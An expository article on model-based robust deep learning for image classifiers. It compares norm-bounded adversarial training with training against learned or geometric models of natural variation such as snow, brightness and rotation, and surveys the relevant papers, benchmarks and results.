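# Model-based robust deep learning: training networks against natural variation

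## Robust training and generative models: the basics

Model-based robust deep learning trains neural networks, so far mostly image classifiers, to stay accurate when ordinary conditions change. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) illustrates the problem with two pictures of the same traffic sign, one taken on a sunny day and one in a snowstorm. A person can read the sign in both, but a network trained only on clear-weather pictures can easily misread the snowy one, because snow alters a large share of the pixels at once and nothing in the training data showed that such a change doesn't affect the label.

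Natural variation is a change in the input, such as in weather, lighting, background or blur, that leaves the correct label the same. Model-based robust training starts with a function that takes an image and returns the same scene under other conditions, with a setting for the strength of the effect. Rotation has a known formula, but adding snow to a photograph does not, so a second neural network has to learn that function from example images. The classifier then trains on the images the function produces, with their original labels. Most versions of the method search for the hardest of these images and train on those. Training against a worst case and generating images with a neural network both predate this approach.

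### Standard training and adversarial training

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, here an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. In a neural network, many adjustable numbers, the weights w, determine which label an image gets. A loss function ℓ(x, y; w) measures how badly the network does on image x when the correct label is y. The most common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is close to 0 when that probability is near 1, about 0.7 when it is one half, and about 4.6 when it is one percent.

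Standard training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

min over w of E[ ℓ(x, y; w) ]

E is the average over the distribution that the examples come from. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so in practice training minimises the average loss over the training set. This is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. For each small batch of examples, the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a small step against the gradient.

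Networks that come out of this procedure have an odd weakness. A carefully chosen change, too small for a person to notice, can flip the answer on an image that the network had classified correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the defence against such changes as a single optimisation problem:

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; w) ]

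Here δ is a list of numbers to add to the image, one for each pixel value, and ε limits its size. The inner part attacks the network by holding the weights fixed and searching for the allowed δ that maximizes the loss on this one image. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the attacked images. This is called adversarial training. When ε is zero, the only allowed δ is zero, so the problem reduces to standard training. If the loss is small even at the true worst δ for an image, then no perturbation within the limit can fool the network on that image.

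How much a given budget allows depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses a typical ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes. This budget lets every value change by up to 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If all of them change by 8 levels, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also allow three values to change from 0 to 255 while the rest stay the same, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

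For a large neural network the inner maximisation has no practical exact solution, so training relies on an approximate search, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). It works as follows for the ℓ∞ norm:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
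3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Clip any value that has drifted more than ε from where it started, so that the image returns to the allowed set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Each round of PGD replaces the current image x′ with Π(x′ + α · sign(∇ℓ(x′, y; w))), where the gradient is taken with respect to the image and Π projects the result back onto the allowed set. The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training.

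The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and PGD could in principle get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The peaks they found were far apart but had similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The evidence covers small images and additive pixel changes, so it doesn't show whether a search over settings for snow would behave as well.

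A network can remain weak even against the kind of attack it was trained on. The group's best CIFAR-10 network of 2017 classified 46 percent of test images correctly under the strongest attack, compared with more than 89 percent for its MNIST counterpart.

### Distribution shift, and two ways to score robustness

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) states that standard training is guaranteed to give a meaningful model only if the training and deployment data come independently from the same distribution. Distribution shift is any violation of this condition. For example, a sign classifier may be trained on summer pictures from one region and used in another region in January. The way people collect data can cause similar problems. If most training pictures of one kind of sign happen to have blue sky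 behind them, the classifier can use blue sky as a cue for that sign, and its accuracy falls when the sky is grey. Statisticians call such a cue a spurious correlation.

The obvious remedy, adding some bad-weather or blurred pictures to the training set, helps less than one might hope. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, cite earlier experiments in which further training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types.

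They also distinguish two ways of scoring a classifier f under altered conditions. Average-case robustness is its accuracy when a corruption c comes at random from a set C of plausible ones, ideally with the frequency that each has in the world:

E over c from C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Worst-case robustness is the accuracy that remains after the most damaging change in an allowed set:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ), for a small budget b

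Read literally, that second formula uses one δ for all images. The adversarial training problem is harsher because it uses a separate δ for each image, and researchers usually run the test this way too.

A classifier's average and worst-case scores can differ widely. Suppose someone renders a single photograph under 100 settings of snow and the classifier gets 97 of them right. Its average score for that photograph is 97 percent, and its worst-case score is zero. No adversary chooses the weather, which is a reason to use the average. But a car that misreads a sign in one particular kind of blizzard will tend to misread it whenever that kind of blizzard returns, which is a reason to look at the worst case too.

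### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

A generative model is a network that learns from a collection of images to produce new ones like them. Model-based training needs a narrower kind of network, one that alters a given image in a controllable way. Researchers have built such networks from general-purpose parts.

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a monograph that also covers the older families, explain the drawback: the codes have no particular arrangement, so a code picked at random usually decodes into a meaningless picture. In the variational autoencoder (VAE) the encoder gives a small cloud of possible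 codes for each image, a Gaussian distribution q(z|x), in place of a single point. Training maximises

E over z from q(z|x) of log p(x|z) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it keeps the clouds close to a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. After training, one can draw a code from p(z) and decode it into a plausible image. In a conditional version, the networks also receive another input, such as a clean photograph, so the code only has to describe how the image differs from it.

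VAEs have two well-known faults. First, where the code distributions of different images overlap, the decoder minimizes squared error by outputting an average of those images, which looks blurred. Second, a decoder powerful enough to work without the code may end up not using it, so that changing the code doesn't change the image. The code then couldn't be used to control, for example, the strength of snowfall.

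Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network, the generator g, turns random noise z into an image. Another, the discriminator D, takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real one from the training set. The authors compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve. The objective is

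min over g, max over D of E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(g(z))) ]

*Generative Models* (2026) describes a training loop in which each network takes one gradient step on a small batch, and the generator then produces new samples for the next round. With unlimited capacity and an optimal discriminator in every round, the generator's images would end up with exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator would output one half everywhere. In practice, training is often unstable, and the generator can collapse into producing only a few different images. GANs are attractive here because the discriminator compares whole collections of images, so nobody has to supply the correct output for each input.

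A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. A fixed procedure first adds Gaussian noise to a training image in many small steps, until only noise remains. After step i, the image is x_i = a_i · x_0 + √(1 − a_i²) · noise, where x_0 is the clean image and a_i shrinks towards zero as i increases. A network then learns to reverse one step at a time. The exact reverse step depends on the distribution of all images, which is unknown. Given the clean image, however, the reverse step is a Gaussian with a known formula, and Lai and colleagues prove that training towards this known target leads to the same solution as training towards the unknown one. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. This is slower than a GAN, which needs a single pass, but an extra term at each step, known as guidance, can steer the result towards a chosen attribute.

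### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Much of the evidence on natural variation comes from test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich released. For ImageNet-C they took the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of corruption:

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
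| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Software produces all of these images. The fog, for example, comes from an algorithm that generates a different random cloud-like texture for each image. A network that does well on the snow images has therefore coped with rendered snow added to photographs taken in other weather.

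Each type of corruption comes at five severities, from 1, which can be barely visible, to 5, which can nearly destroy the image. This gives 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C is a companion dataset for the small CIFAR-10 images.

Fog often obscures an object more than a brightness change does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruption types. For each type, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, made 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet on clean images. The figure was 57 percent under brightness changes, so ResNet-50 kept nearly all of its lead, but it lost most of that lead under frosted-glass blur, where the figure was 89 percent. The average over all 15 types was 76.7 percent. These figures describe the networks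 of 2019, but researchers kept using the scoring method after that.

The release came with a rule that researchers should avoid training on the 15 corruptions, because doing so would make a network look more robust than it is. Four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are provided for tuning. Model-based training fits poorly with this rule because its purpose is to learn a particular kind of variation, and a good score on that kind is weak evidence about any other.

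### Origins of the approach

The first of the founding papers, by Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind, appeared in December 2019 and used a GAN whose latent code separates label-relevant features from the rest. In 2020, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania named the approach and gave it its general form, which replaces x + δ with a model of natural variation, G(x, δ). They learned G from unpaired collections of images. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), Wong and Kolter instead trained a conditional VAE on pairs, each containing an image and an altered version of it. They describe the Pennsylvania paper as concurrent work and the most similar to their own.

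Robey included the 2020 paper as a chapter in his doctoral thesis, which is dated 2024 and went online in September 2025. The chapter keeps the paper's title and is the first in the part on distribution shifts, which is separate from the part on norm-bounded perturbations.

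## Why norm-bounded perturbations miss natural variation

Adversarial training tries to protect a network against perturbations within a norm ball, the set of all images within a distance ε of a given image. Most natural variation moves an image far outside that ball. A change in brightness is a good example because it is simple enough to calculate by hand.

### How far a brightness change moves an image

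Suppose someone adds 0.25 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, ignoring for now that no value can exceed 1. The picture gets brighter and its label stays the same. The ℓ∞ distance between the old and new versions is 0.25, or 64 levels, which is about 8 times the usual budget of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance is

0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9

or about 28 times an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Clipping doesn't change this much. If a quarter of the values are already at 1 and can't rise, the other 2,304 still give an ℓ2 distance of 12.

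By the same arithmetic, the largest uniform brightening that fits inside the ball is 8 levels for the ℓ∞ budget and about 2.3 levels for the ℓ2 budget, both smaller than the change in brightness caused by a passing cloud.

Norm bounds handle small movements even worse. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 values (32 pixels in three colours) between 0 and 1. The ℓ2 distance is 9.8. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible between any two images, so an ℓ∞ ball wide enough to include this shift includes every image.

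### Why a larger ball is no cure

If ε were raised to 0.25, a network that gave the right label everywhere in the larger ball would also label the brighter picture correctly. But the other images in that ball would make this approach a problem.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212 for training images and 0.220 for test images. The average was 0.479. They considered this encouraging because even the smallest distance is about seven times the usual perturbation budget.

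They also proved that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to every change up to size r. This classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. If an image of class y moves by less than r, it is still less than r from class y and more than 2r − r = r from every other class, so its label stays y. If the measured distances hold for CIFAR-10 images in general, r is 0.106, or about 27 levels.

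The guarantee fails when the perturbation budget exceeds r. If two differently labelled images are 2r apart, the image halfway between them then lies in both perturbation balls and would need both labels. With a budget of 0.25, this happens for any two differently labelled images less than 0.5 apart. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image is 0.479, so the conflict affects typical images as well as unusual ones.

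Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, examined 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the ℓ2 distance to the nearest image of another class ranged from 3.61 to 18.57. Balls of radius 13.9 overlap whenever their centres are less than 27.7 apart, so at that radius every image in the sample would conflict with at least one image of another class. In ℓ∞ the smallest distance was 0.27, larger than the figure from Yang and colleagues, probably because Risse and colleagues used fewer images. They put the point where accuracy and robustness must trade off at about 0.25, but by the halfway argument it comes at half the smallest distance.

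In the same measurements, two German traffic signs of different classes were only 0.07 apart in ℓ∞, which leaves even less room for perturbations. Half of that distance is 9 levels, so the usual budget of 8 nearly reaches the limit. Poor light may be part of the reason. Dimming multiplies every pixel value by the same factor, so it shrinks the distances between pictures by that factor too. Two signs 0.28 apart in daylight are 0.07 apart at a quarter of the brightness. Natural variation can therefore also change how much a fixed budget allows.

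Are pixel distances a sensible way to compare images at all? *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) uses ℓ2 for distances between classes because, it argues, the ℓ∞ distance between two images is always close to 1. That is roughly right for MNIST, where Risse and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.88, but it doesn't hold for nearest neighbours in CIFAR-10. A result from Yang and colleagues is more troubling. They repeated their measurement after assigning the labels at random, and the average distance in the CIFAR-10 training set barely moved, from 0.479 to 0.476. For a typical picture, then, the nearest image of another class is hardly farther away than the nearest image would be if classes meant nothing. (The smallest distance did change, from 0.212 to 0.125.)

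The larger ball also contains a vast number of patterns that never occur in photographs. If each of the 3,072 values may go up by 0.25, go down by 0.25 or stay the same, there are 3^3072 combinations, a number with 1,466 digits. Only three of them are uniform changes in brightness, counting no change. If every value changes by 0.25 in a random direction, the perturbation has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size as the one that brightens the picture, but the result looks like heavy static. Its average brightness typically differs from the original's by only about one level.

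A single number describes brightness, so all the brighter and darker versions of a picture lie along one line in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Robey and colleagues draw the same contrast between natural variation in general and norm-bounded perturbations. The images that a model of natural variation can produce from one photograph form a thin surface with no more dimensions than the nuisance parameter. That surface can reach far from the original in a few directions, while a norm ball reaches equally far in all of them.

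### Excessive invariance

A network can also fail by giving the same answer when the correct label has changed, which is called excessive invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found this in networks with only standard training. They built an image classifier that can also run backwards, because it outputs both the class scores and all the remaining information about the image. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining information from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. A gradient search produced similar failures in an ordinary 152-layer network. These experiments put no limit on the size of the change.

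Norm-bounded training can cause the same failure inside the ball. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. Few perturbations push a pixel across the threshold, so the classifier is very robust in ℓ∞. But any stroke fainter than 0.5 is erased before the image reaches the network, so a picture of a 4 can become identical to a picture of a 1.

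Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* why no choice of ε avoids the problem. A distance is aligned with human judgement if every image with the same label as an image x is closer to x than any image with a different label. Pixel norms are not aligned in this sense. In one of the paper's examples, a change of ℓ2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

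Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest image with a different label. If the budget is at most ε*, images with the same label as x can lie outside the ball, and the network may misclassify them. If the budget is larger than ε*, the ball contains an image with a different label, and a network that is robust throughout the ball must misclassify that image.

An aligned distance would solve this, but finding one is provably as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

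To test how much this matters in practice, they altered MNIST digits so that people would read them differently. For each digit, an algorithm searched for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then changed the original towards it within a fixed budget. Forty people labelled the results along with unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label. The researchers then checked how often networks agreed with the human label on the images that people had relabelled:

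| Change allowed | Images with a new human label | Undefended network agrees | Network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, about 26 on average | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The robust network did worse than the undefended one in every row, though only the middle row tests it within the budget it was trained for. The algorithm made only 100 images for each norm and budget, so the samples are small.

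Their most striking case is a network with a certificate, meaning a proof that it keeps the correct label for 87 percent of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the algorithm had altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and the network agreed with people on 12 percent of those. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit alters the true label.

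These results also make the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between images less reassuring. They found that MNIST training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, which suggests that budgets up to about 0.37 are safe. Yet people gave new labels to a fifth of the digits altered by no more than 0.3. A dataset doesn't include every image that a person could recognise, so the distances within it overstate how far an image can change before its class does. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25 levels could reliably fool human labellers. That is below the 27 levels that the measured distances suggest are safe, and the brightness change needs a budget of 64 levels.

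Ordinary test scores can miss this failure because a dataset may contain cues that are predictive and hard to disturb but have little to do with what the label means. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, even though people don't recognise an 8 by counting pixels. A network that relies on such a cue can score well on both accuracy and norm-bounded robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to discourage these shortcuts by slightly rotating and shifting the training digits before adding the norm-bounded change. With this natural variation, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

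All the human tests used MNIST, and the altered images used budgets roughly ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10. The paper reports that MNIST networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were also more vulnerable than undefended ones. Some effect at smaller budgets is therefore plausible for other datasets, but its size is unknown.

### Norm-bounded training under common corruptions

Robustness inside a norm ball does not guarantee robustness outside it. Training could still help there, but the evidence is mixed and depends on the type of corruption. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on random Gaussian noise both made networks better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and changes in contrast (*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, 2019).

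Adversarial training helps more against noise and blur than against fog and contrast changes. One explanation is spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Fine texture has a high frequency, and a broad patch of sky has a low one. Adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on fine detail, which small pixel changes can easily disturb. This helps with noise, which mostly affects fine detail, and with blur, which removes it. Fog and contrast changes affect the broad patterns that the network still depends on.

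A rough calculation shows how the loss might arise. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels can erase any pattern that stands out by less than 8, so adversarial training discourages the network from using such faint patterns. If the picture's contrast is then reduced to a quarter, a pattern that stood out by 30 levels stands out by only 7.5, which is faint enough that the network has learned to ignore it. A real network is more complicated, but the direction of the effect matches the finding.

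The split also makes average scores hard to interpret. Noise and blur account for seven of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, so a method can improve the average while making a network worse in fog. Such a method would be a poor choice for a car that has to read signs in bad weather.

Kireev and colleagues, in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), found that norm-bounded adversarial training is a strong baseline on these test sets if the budget is chosen well, and that small budgets work best. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where the best overall accuracy came from a training radius less than a fifth of the one derived from the distance between classes. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, the best radius was about twice the derived one.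 Class distances are therefore a poor guide to the right budget. For real images the useful budgets seem to be small, which is another argument against enlarging the norm ball to cover natural variation such as weather.

Even for noise, training on the corruption itself leaves many errors. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) estimated how likely networks trained on noise were to make a mistake when random Gaussian noise was added to each CIFAR test image. The networks misclassified many noisy versions of most test images, so the mistakes were not confined to a few difficult images.

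Robey and colleagues report that model-based training outperforms adversarial training, one of their baselines, on shifts such as snow and changes in brightness.

### The case for keeping norm balls

The norm ball is still useful, mainly because anyone can check whether an image belongs to it by subtracting the original, finding the largest difference and comparing it with ε. Nobody can do that for the set of all snowy versions of a photograph. In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that norm-bounded perturbations allow researchers to measure robustness, and that anything beyond them is hard to formalise. In their 2019 paper, they still call norm-bounded robustness a useful benchmark task.

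An exact definition also makes proofs possible. A certificate covers every image in the ball, including ones that no attack has tried. This guarantee is meaningful at small budgets, where the ball is unlikely to contain images with other labels. Ordinary networks also seem capable of this kind of robustness. Yang and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 with access to the test images, which a normal evaluation would not allow, and it classified 99.99 percent of them correctly under attack at the usual budget. A network of that kind can therefore represent a robust solution for those images, but it is hard to find one that also works on images it hasn't seen.

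Researchers can compare attacks directly because they all search the same set of perturbations. The attack that leaves a given network with lower accuracy has found more damaging perturbations. In his thesis, Robey compares a new attack with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255. The new attack runs for 30 steps from a single start, and AutoAttack for 100 steps with five restarts. By contrast, if two teams each report accuracy in snow, their results may differ because they rendered different snow.

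Comparisons between training methods are less reliable, because the ranking can depend on ε. Risse and colleagues tested several small CIFAR-10 networks at three values of ε. At 1/255, the adversarially trained network had the lowest error, 38 percent, compared with 43 percent for a network trained with a method designed for provable guarantees. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network had the higher error of the two, 92 percent compared with 73 percent. Risse and colleagues recommend plotting the error for every value of ε instead of reporting it at one. Of the 22 conference papers on adversarial robustness that they checked, 12 gave results for only a single value.

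The norm ball also fits one real threat well, that of someone who can edit an image file and wants the change to go unnoticed. Such an attacker has good reason to keep every pixel close to its original value. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, reports that most attack scenarios limit the size of the perturbation for this reason. Robey and colleagues agree that adversarial training can deal with this kind of deliberate tampering. The norm ball doesn't cover every deliberate attack, though. The survey also describes printed patches that make a classifier misread a traffic sign. Such a patch can change the pixels it covers by far more than 8 levels, and it has to keep working as the light and the viewing angle change.

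## Putting natural variation into the training objective

Robey and colleagues keep the two-part structure of adversarial training but change what the adversary may do to the image. Instead of adding a small number to each pixel value, the adversary passes the whole image x through a model of natural variation, G(x, δ). The nuisance parameter δ is a short list of numbers that sets the new conditions. In a model of snow, for example, one value of δ might give a light dusting and another a blizzard. The nuisance space Δ contains every value that training may use. The objective is

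min over w of E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

The inner search now looks for the conditions under which the network does worst on an image. The outer part works as before.

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ is the norm ball ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. In this case, δ = 0 returns the original image. A model of snow may have no δ that does this, so a network could do well on this objective and still misclassify an image without snow. The training algorithms address this by adding the loss on the original image.

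Training against the worst case also limits the average loss, because the average under any distribution over Δ can't exceed the worst loss over Δ. Lowering the objective therefore lowers an upper bound on the average loss after deployment, even when the distribution of conditions is unknown. However, the training may reduce accuracy in common conditions to improve it in rare ones.

### The images that one input can become

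For a fixed image x, the model can produce the set

B(x) = { G(x, δ) : δ in Δ }

The inner maximisation finds the image in B(x) with the highest loss. B(x) is the thin surface that replaces the norm ball, and it can extend far from x, as it does for rotation.

The angle is a single number, so the rotated versions of a picture lie along a curve that returns to its starting point after a full turn. For a CIFAR-10-sized picture with a black left half and a white right half, a rotation of 180 degrees, halfway along the curve, switches every value between 0 and 1. The ℓ2 distance from the original is 55.4, the largest possible between two images of that size.

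B(x) is also easier to search when δ has few dimensions. Trying ten values for each number in δ takes 100 combinations if there are two numbers and 100 million if there are eight. If δ held a separate change for each of 3,072 pixel values, the search would take 10^3072 combinations.

### Choosing the nuisance space

Robey and colleagues argue that δ needs enough numbers to capture the variation but few enough to search efficiently. They used two for small images, such as MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers. They used eight for German traffic signs at 64 × 64 pixels, and found that eight still worked for ImageNet images at 224 × 224. In each case Δ was the cube in which every number runs from −1 to 1. They call this choice "not fundamental" and planned to vary it. Elsewhere in the paper they give Δ as the eight-dimensional cube from 0 to 1, which has 1/256 of the volume of the eight-dimensional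 cube from −1 to 1.

The same cube covers a much smaller share of the values δ takes in training when δ has eight dimensions than when it has two. The generative model used for G is trained with each number in δ drawn from a standard Gaussian. One number falls between −1 and 1 about 68 percent of the time, but two both do so 47 percent of the time, and eight all do so only 5 percent of the time. In eight dimensions, the cube therefore leaves out most of the settings on which the model trained. Some of those settings may produce harsher weather, though nothing forces a larger number to mean heavier snow. In his thesis, Robey describes two-dimensional models and draws δ from the Gaussian itself, which has no outer limit.

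If Δ is too small, training leaves out the harder conditions, and the upper bound on the average loss doesn't cover them. Giving Δ too few dimensions can have a similar effect. Eight numbers can set the density of a snowfall and perhaps the size of the flakes, but they can't set the position of every flake independently.

If Δ is too large, some settings destroy or change the label. Robey and colleagues illustrate a known model with rotation, letting Δ cover the full circle. This range is too wide for handwritten digits, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9. Suppose the turned 6 and an upright 9 are exactly the same image. The network has to give that image one set of probabilities, so the best it can do is assign one half to each digit, with a loss of about 0.7 in both cases. Training therefore cannot bring the average worst-case loss on such a pair below about 0.7.

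### What the objective takes for granted

The objective attaches the label y to every image in B(x), so it assumes that G preserves the label for every δ in Δ. Robey states this assumption in his thesis and points out that norm-bounded training relies on it too. Whether it holds depends on Δ as well as G, since a 6 rotated by 20 degrees is still a 6 but looks like a 9 when rotated by 180.

Searching for the worst case makes violations more damaging. Suppose 1 setting in 100 hides a traffic sign completely. Training on random settings then shows the network an unreadable sign in about 1 image in 100. A search over all 100 settings will pick the unreadable version nearly every time, because it usually has the highest loss.

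G also has to cover the variation that occurs in the world. If real snow sticks to signs but G only generates falling flakes, the worst-case loss over Δ does not bound the loss on a sign with snow stuck to it.

Finally, B(x) should contain little besides realistic variation. A model that adds snow might also blur the lettering or shift the colours. The network would then learn to tolerate those side effects too, which would take extra training effort and might reduce accuracy. The objective does not test any of these assumptions.

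### Rotations and shifts

Geometry supplies models that need no learning. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied a model with three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift a and a vertical shift b. With positions measured from the centre of the image, the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b

The new position usually falls between pixels, so the software blends neighbouring pixel values. It fills any empty space at the edges with black. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of about 10 percent of the image size, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet.

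For testing, they tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 per image, and counted an image as correct only if the network got all of them right. For training, they used a faster approximation called worst-of-k. They drew k random settings for each image, ran the network on all the resulting versions and trained on the one with the highest loss. With k = 10, this takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, so training takes about six times as long. They chose random draws partly because gradient search often missed the worst settings.

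| Training method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst of 775 | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Adversarial (ℓ∞) | 80.2% | 6.0% | not reported | not reported |
| One random setting per image | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

Norm-bounded training hardly helped on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26 percent to 1.2 percent. The ImageNet results are the strongest evidence for searching over Δ. Training with random settings lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points and barely improved worst-case accuracy, while worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered images.

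The standard CIFAR-10 network still classified 61 percent of images correctly under a single random setting, so the 2.8 percent figure reflects a severe test. But ten random tries per image were enough to lower its accuracy to 20 percent, so finding these failures doesn't require a sophisticated attack.

Engstrom and colleagues also trained with a wider range of rotations and shifts, up to 40 degrees and about 13 percent of the image size, and tested on the original range. With worst-of-10 training, worst-case accuracy rose from 69.2 to 71.2 percent on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it fell from 52.8 to 50.2 percent, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.5 points. Training on a wider range of variation than expected may therefore help or hurt, depending on the data.

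The same function can also be used after training to make several randomly rotated and shifted copies of an image. The network classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Together with worst-of-10 training, this raised worst-case accuracy to 82 percent on CIFAR-10 and 56 percent on ImageNet.

Even these simple models introduce unintended changes. When a picture is rotated, its empty corners must be filled, and black is an arbitrary choice. Engstrom and colleagues also tried filling them with a mirror image of the picture's edge. Networks trained with one filling were significantly less accurate when tested with the other. Choosing the filling at random for each training image largely solved the problem. The networks apparently relied on a detail of G unrelated to rotation, and a learned model of snow could contain many such details that are harder to spot.

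Blending neighbouring pixels causes a subtler error. Each rotation blurs the image slightly, so two turns of 15 degrees don't give the same result as one turn of 30, as they would in exact geometry. *TSS* (2020), a paper on proving robustness to image transformations, therefore handles rotation and scaling separately from brightness, contrast, shifts and Gaussian blur.

### Background colours for handwritten digits

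Robey and colleagues give a five-line routine that changes the background colour of an MNIST digit. Its inputs are a colour picture of the digit with three identical layers and a colour δ = (r, g, b), where each number is between 0 and 255. The first line creates a blank picture of the same size, and the next three fill its red, green and blue layers with r, g and b. The last line replaces every value of 12 or less in the original picture with the matching value from the coloured picture and keeps the rest.

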